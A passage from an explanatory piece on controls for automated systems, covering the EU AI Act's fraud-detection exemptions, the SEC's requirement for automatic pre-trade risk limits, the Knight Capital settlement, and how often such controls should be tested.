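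The invoice company would probably have none of these duties. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, according to a presentation by the Bank of Finland. In *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the law firm William Fry describes a wider exception for systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud, even if they would otherwise count as high-risk. The company could still keep the same records voluntarily, and its suppliers could require them in their contracts.

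Some industries already have stricter rules. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. The rule legally requires a tripwire that fails closed, whether or not the trading software uses AI. In 2013, Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule. It had set a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it by blocking orders.

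The SEC's rule also requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply. The proof-test formula suggests that annual reviews are too rare for an important control. If such a control silently broke once every five years on average, and only the annual review could reveal the fault, it would be out of action about 10% of the time.
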